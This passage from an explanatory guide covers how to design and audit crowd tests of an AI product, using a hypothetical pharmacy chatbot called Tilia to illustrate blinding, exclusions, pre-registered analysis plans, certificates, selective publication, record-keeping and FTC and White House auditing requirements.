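An FDA reader study is the closest of the three to a test of whether an AI system helps people make better decisions. A study of software that finds tumours might work like this:

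1. Independent experts establish which of 300 scans show a tumour, using biopsies where possible.
2. Fifteen radiologists who don't know the answers read every scan, some scans with the software and some without.
3. At least four weeks later, they read the scans again under the opposite condition. The gap makes them less likely to remember their first answers.
4. An analyst compares their errors with and without the software, following a plan written before the study.

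The analysis has to allow for differences among radiologists and among scans. If the software helped only one of the 15 radiologists, or only on a few unusual scans, the average might improve, but there would be little reason to expect the same benefit elsewhere. Treating all 4,500 readings in each condition as independent would make the result look far too certain.

The pharmacy chain could borrow this design if its shop assistants used Tilia to help customers. Fifteen assistants could advise on the same 200 written questions with and without Tilia, and pharmacists could judge the advice without knowing which answers Tilia had informed. This would show whether Tilia makes the assistants' advice less dangerous. It wouldn't show how often customers come to harm when they use Tilia alone at home, because customers lack the assistants' training.

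### Blinding, exclusions and plans

People who know what result a sponsor wants may try to provide it. In Marria v. Broaddus (2002), a court excluded a questionnaire for prison administrators that opened with "We need your help" and an explanation that their answers would help defend a prison department's policy. Tilia's raters shouldn't know that the chain hopes for a pass, or which of two versions is the new one. The pharmacists who check the advice shouldn't see the crowd's ratings first.

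Whom the testers exclude can also change the result. According to Diamond and colleagues, there is no agreed standard for when an answer is suspiciously fast. Some researchers remove anyone who took less than a third of the median time. Removing unusually slow people can be worse, since a rater who looks up the leaflet for warfarin may be both the slowest and the best. The guide therefore says that the opposing party in a case should generally be able to get the data from the people removed, and the reasons for removing them, so that its own expert can repeat the analysis.

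The analyst's other choices matter just as much. For example, Tilia's score falls from 94% to 80% if a single objection is enough to fail an answer. An analyst who sees both scores before choosing the rule will be tempted to choose the one that gives the higher score. A written plan prevents this only if someone outside the company can confirm when it was written.

US courts encourage plans written before testing but don't require them. In McNeilab v. American Home Products, the judge invited both sides to submit their survey plans, and the plaintiff changed its plan on his advice. Fixing a poor question at that stage is better than arguing about it after hundreds of people have answered it. The FTC order against Workado doesn't require a plan either, but the company must keep its test protocols, any amendments and preliminary analyses, so an investigator could find out whether it changed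 a rule partway through a test.

### What a certificate covers

Suppliers may also offer certificates as a reason to trust them, such as one for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. Information security matters to the pharmacy chain because conversations with Tilia can reveal customers' illnesses, but a supplier can protect those conversations and still hire raters who don't know that warfarin and ibuprofen are a dangerous combination. The supplier would hold the same certificate whether or not Tilia was safe, so the certificate has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of Tilia's safety.

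ISO 20252 is more relevant because it covers market, opinion and social research, including how firms recruit people and document their samples. A certificate suggests that the firm has orderly procedures for this work, but it doesn't show that the 60 Polish raters resembled the chain's customers or were asked sensible questions.

ISO/IEC 17025, the competence standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to use suitable methods, estimate the uncertainty of their measurements and act impartially. Accreditation applies to a listed set of tests, known as the scope, so a laboratory accredited to test phone chargers isn't automatically accredited to judge medical advice. The chain should ask for the scope and check that it includes the kind of test it is buying.

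A buyer may learn more from a firm's answers to detailed questions than from a certificate. SSRS's *ESOMAR 37* (2025) contains the survey firm's answers to a standard list of buyers' questions, with sections on recruitment, sampling, data validation and compliance. These are the firm's own statements, but a client can compare them with a rival's answers or write them into a contract.

### When the client pays and can withhold results

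In most crowd tests, the client pays the supplier, approves the questions and decides who sees the report, and the supplier wants to be hired again. These incentives make a favourable result more likely to reach readers, whether or not it is true. The same concern applies to Prolific's study of its own platform.

Withholding results can remove most of a test's value. Suppose a safe version of Tilia passes a certain test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time. A single pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the chain runs four independent tests and publishes only a pass, it will almost certainly have one to publish if Tilia is safe, but it will also have one 76% of the time if Tilia is dangerous (1 − 0.7⁴). The likelihood ratio falls to 1.3, although the published report looks the same as if the chain had run only one test.

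US litigation allows this kind of selection. Diamond and colleagues explain that parties don't have to present a survey with unfavourable results, and that they wait for the results before deciding whether an expert will testify. But litigation also involves an opponent with a strong incentive to find mistakes, a protection that a crowd test usually lacks. Several courts have also inferred from a missing survey that a proper one would have hurt the party that could have paid for it. Readers of a crowd test can be similarly suspicious if a supplier doesn't report how many conversations its testers held, since it must have that number.

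The guide recommends that lawyers take no part in running the survey or analysing its results, although they may help design relevant questions. The chain could likewise help define dangerous advice but leave the choice of test questions to someone who doesn't benefit from a pass. It could also pay the same fee whatever the result, and give its auditor a list of all the tests it has commissioned.

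Independent testing isn't always a legal requirement. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool to outside testers. The FTC declined, replying that evidence for a claim "can include independent testing" but that its order against Workado already offered enough protection. The order requires Workado to keep any evidence it has that contradicts its claims, so the company couldn't legally delete an unfavourable test of a claim it was still advertising.

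### Checking the ratings later

An auditor who doubts the 94% might want to recount the ratings, have someone else judge the same answers, or question the original raters, each of which requires different records.

To recount the results, an auditor needs every individual rating, including those from people the supplier removed. Diamond and colleagues recommend deleting names, internet addresses and panel ID numbers before sharing such data, but keeping the time each person started and how long they took. The supplier should replace each panel ID with a random code so that the auditor can still see when one person produced, say, 20 of the ratings.

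An auditor who wants the answers judged again needs the conversations, the instructions and the definition of "dangerous". Judging the answers again is often the most useful check, because a new pharmacist can assess Tilia's advice years later, even if none of the original raters can be found. It is also the only way to examine a version that no longer runs.

Questioning the original raters is the hardest check to arrange. Standard practice for in-person surveys is to contact 10–15% of respondents afterwards to confirm that the interview took place. But researchers promise respondents confidentiality, and US courts have often refused to make researchers hand over names. A supplier could instead contact raters whom the auditor has picked at random by rater code, or let the auditor inspect identity records without copying them.

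Even that is possible only while the supplier can reach its raters. Clients of Mechanical Turk normally knew workers by an ID and wrote to them through the platform. Since the marketplace closed, clients who kept only those IDs have had no ordinary way to contact the workers. Keeping copies of the ratings doesn't solve this, so the contract for a crowd test should also specify who can contact the raters if the supplier closes.

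The FTC's orders address some of these difficulties. If IntelliVision relies on an outside tester and can't reasonably get all the documents, it only has to keep those that are reasonably available. Workado must keep the material behind each advertised claim for five years after it last makes the claim. A company under no such order can choose how long to keep its evidence, but it makes little sense to delete it while still advertising the result.

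### The White House deadlines for auditors

Outside auditors will soon have more of this work. On 3 December 2026, the White House published commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed an AI accord with the administration in September. As Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to do the following:

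- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. They don't specify what the auditors must examine, what qualifications they need or whether they will publish anything. The only standards they mention are the companies' own, which are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An auditor could therefore start work before it has any standards to audit against, and then have to use ones written by its client.

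In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that the standards for evidence behind AI performance claims were still developing, but would probably require information about a model's testing and training. Until those standards are established, an auditor has to judge a crowd test mainly by what its report discloses.

### Two write-ups of the same test

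The pharmacy chain could describe its test like this:

> In an independent evaluation, 180 vetted raters in Germany, Poland and Portugal found 94% of Tilia's answers safe. All raters passed strict quality checks, and our supplier holds an ISO 27001 certificate. Tilia is ready for release in all three countries.

An auditor can do almost nothing with this. It doesn't identify the version of Tilia, explain where the questions came from or define "safe". It also leaves out how many raters the supplier removed, how often the remaining raters disagreed, and whether there were other tests.

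The chain could instead write:

> The chain gave its auditor the test plan on 20 April and tested Tilia 2.3 from 4 to 15 May. Under the plan, Tilia could be released only if pharmacists found no answer that could seriously harm an adult who followed it. The auditor drew 100 questions at random from 4,120 that customers had emailed about painkillers, and Tilia answered each once. The supplier recruited 212 people from its opt-in panel. Fourteen left early, and the supplier removed 18 who failed two attention checks, as planned. The other 180, 60 in each country, gave 300 ratings, three per answer. They didn't know who had commissioned the test. All three raters found 80 answers safe, one of the three objected to 14, and two or three objected to 6. Two pharmacists, working separately and without seeing the ratings, judged all 100 answers. Both found the same five dangerous, a rate of 5% (95%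 range 1.6% to 11.3%). For three of those five, at least two of the three raters had found the answer safe. The chain paid the supplier a fixed fee. It ran one earlier test, of Tilia 2.1, and attaches that report. The auditor has the conversations, the instructions and every rating, including those from the people removed. The test didn't cover children or other medicines.

Every figure in the first write-up is accurate, but the second shows that Tilia failed the chain's own test. The auditor can ask a third pharmacist to check the five dangerous answers, find out whether anyone in the crowd objected to the three that most raters passed, and tell the chain not to release this version.
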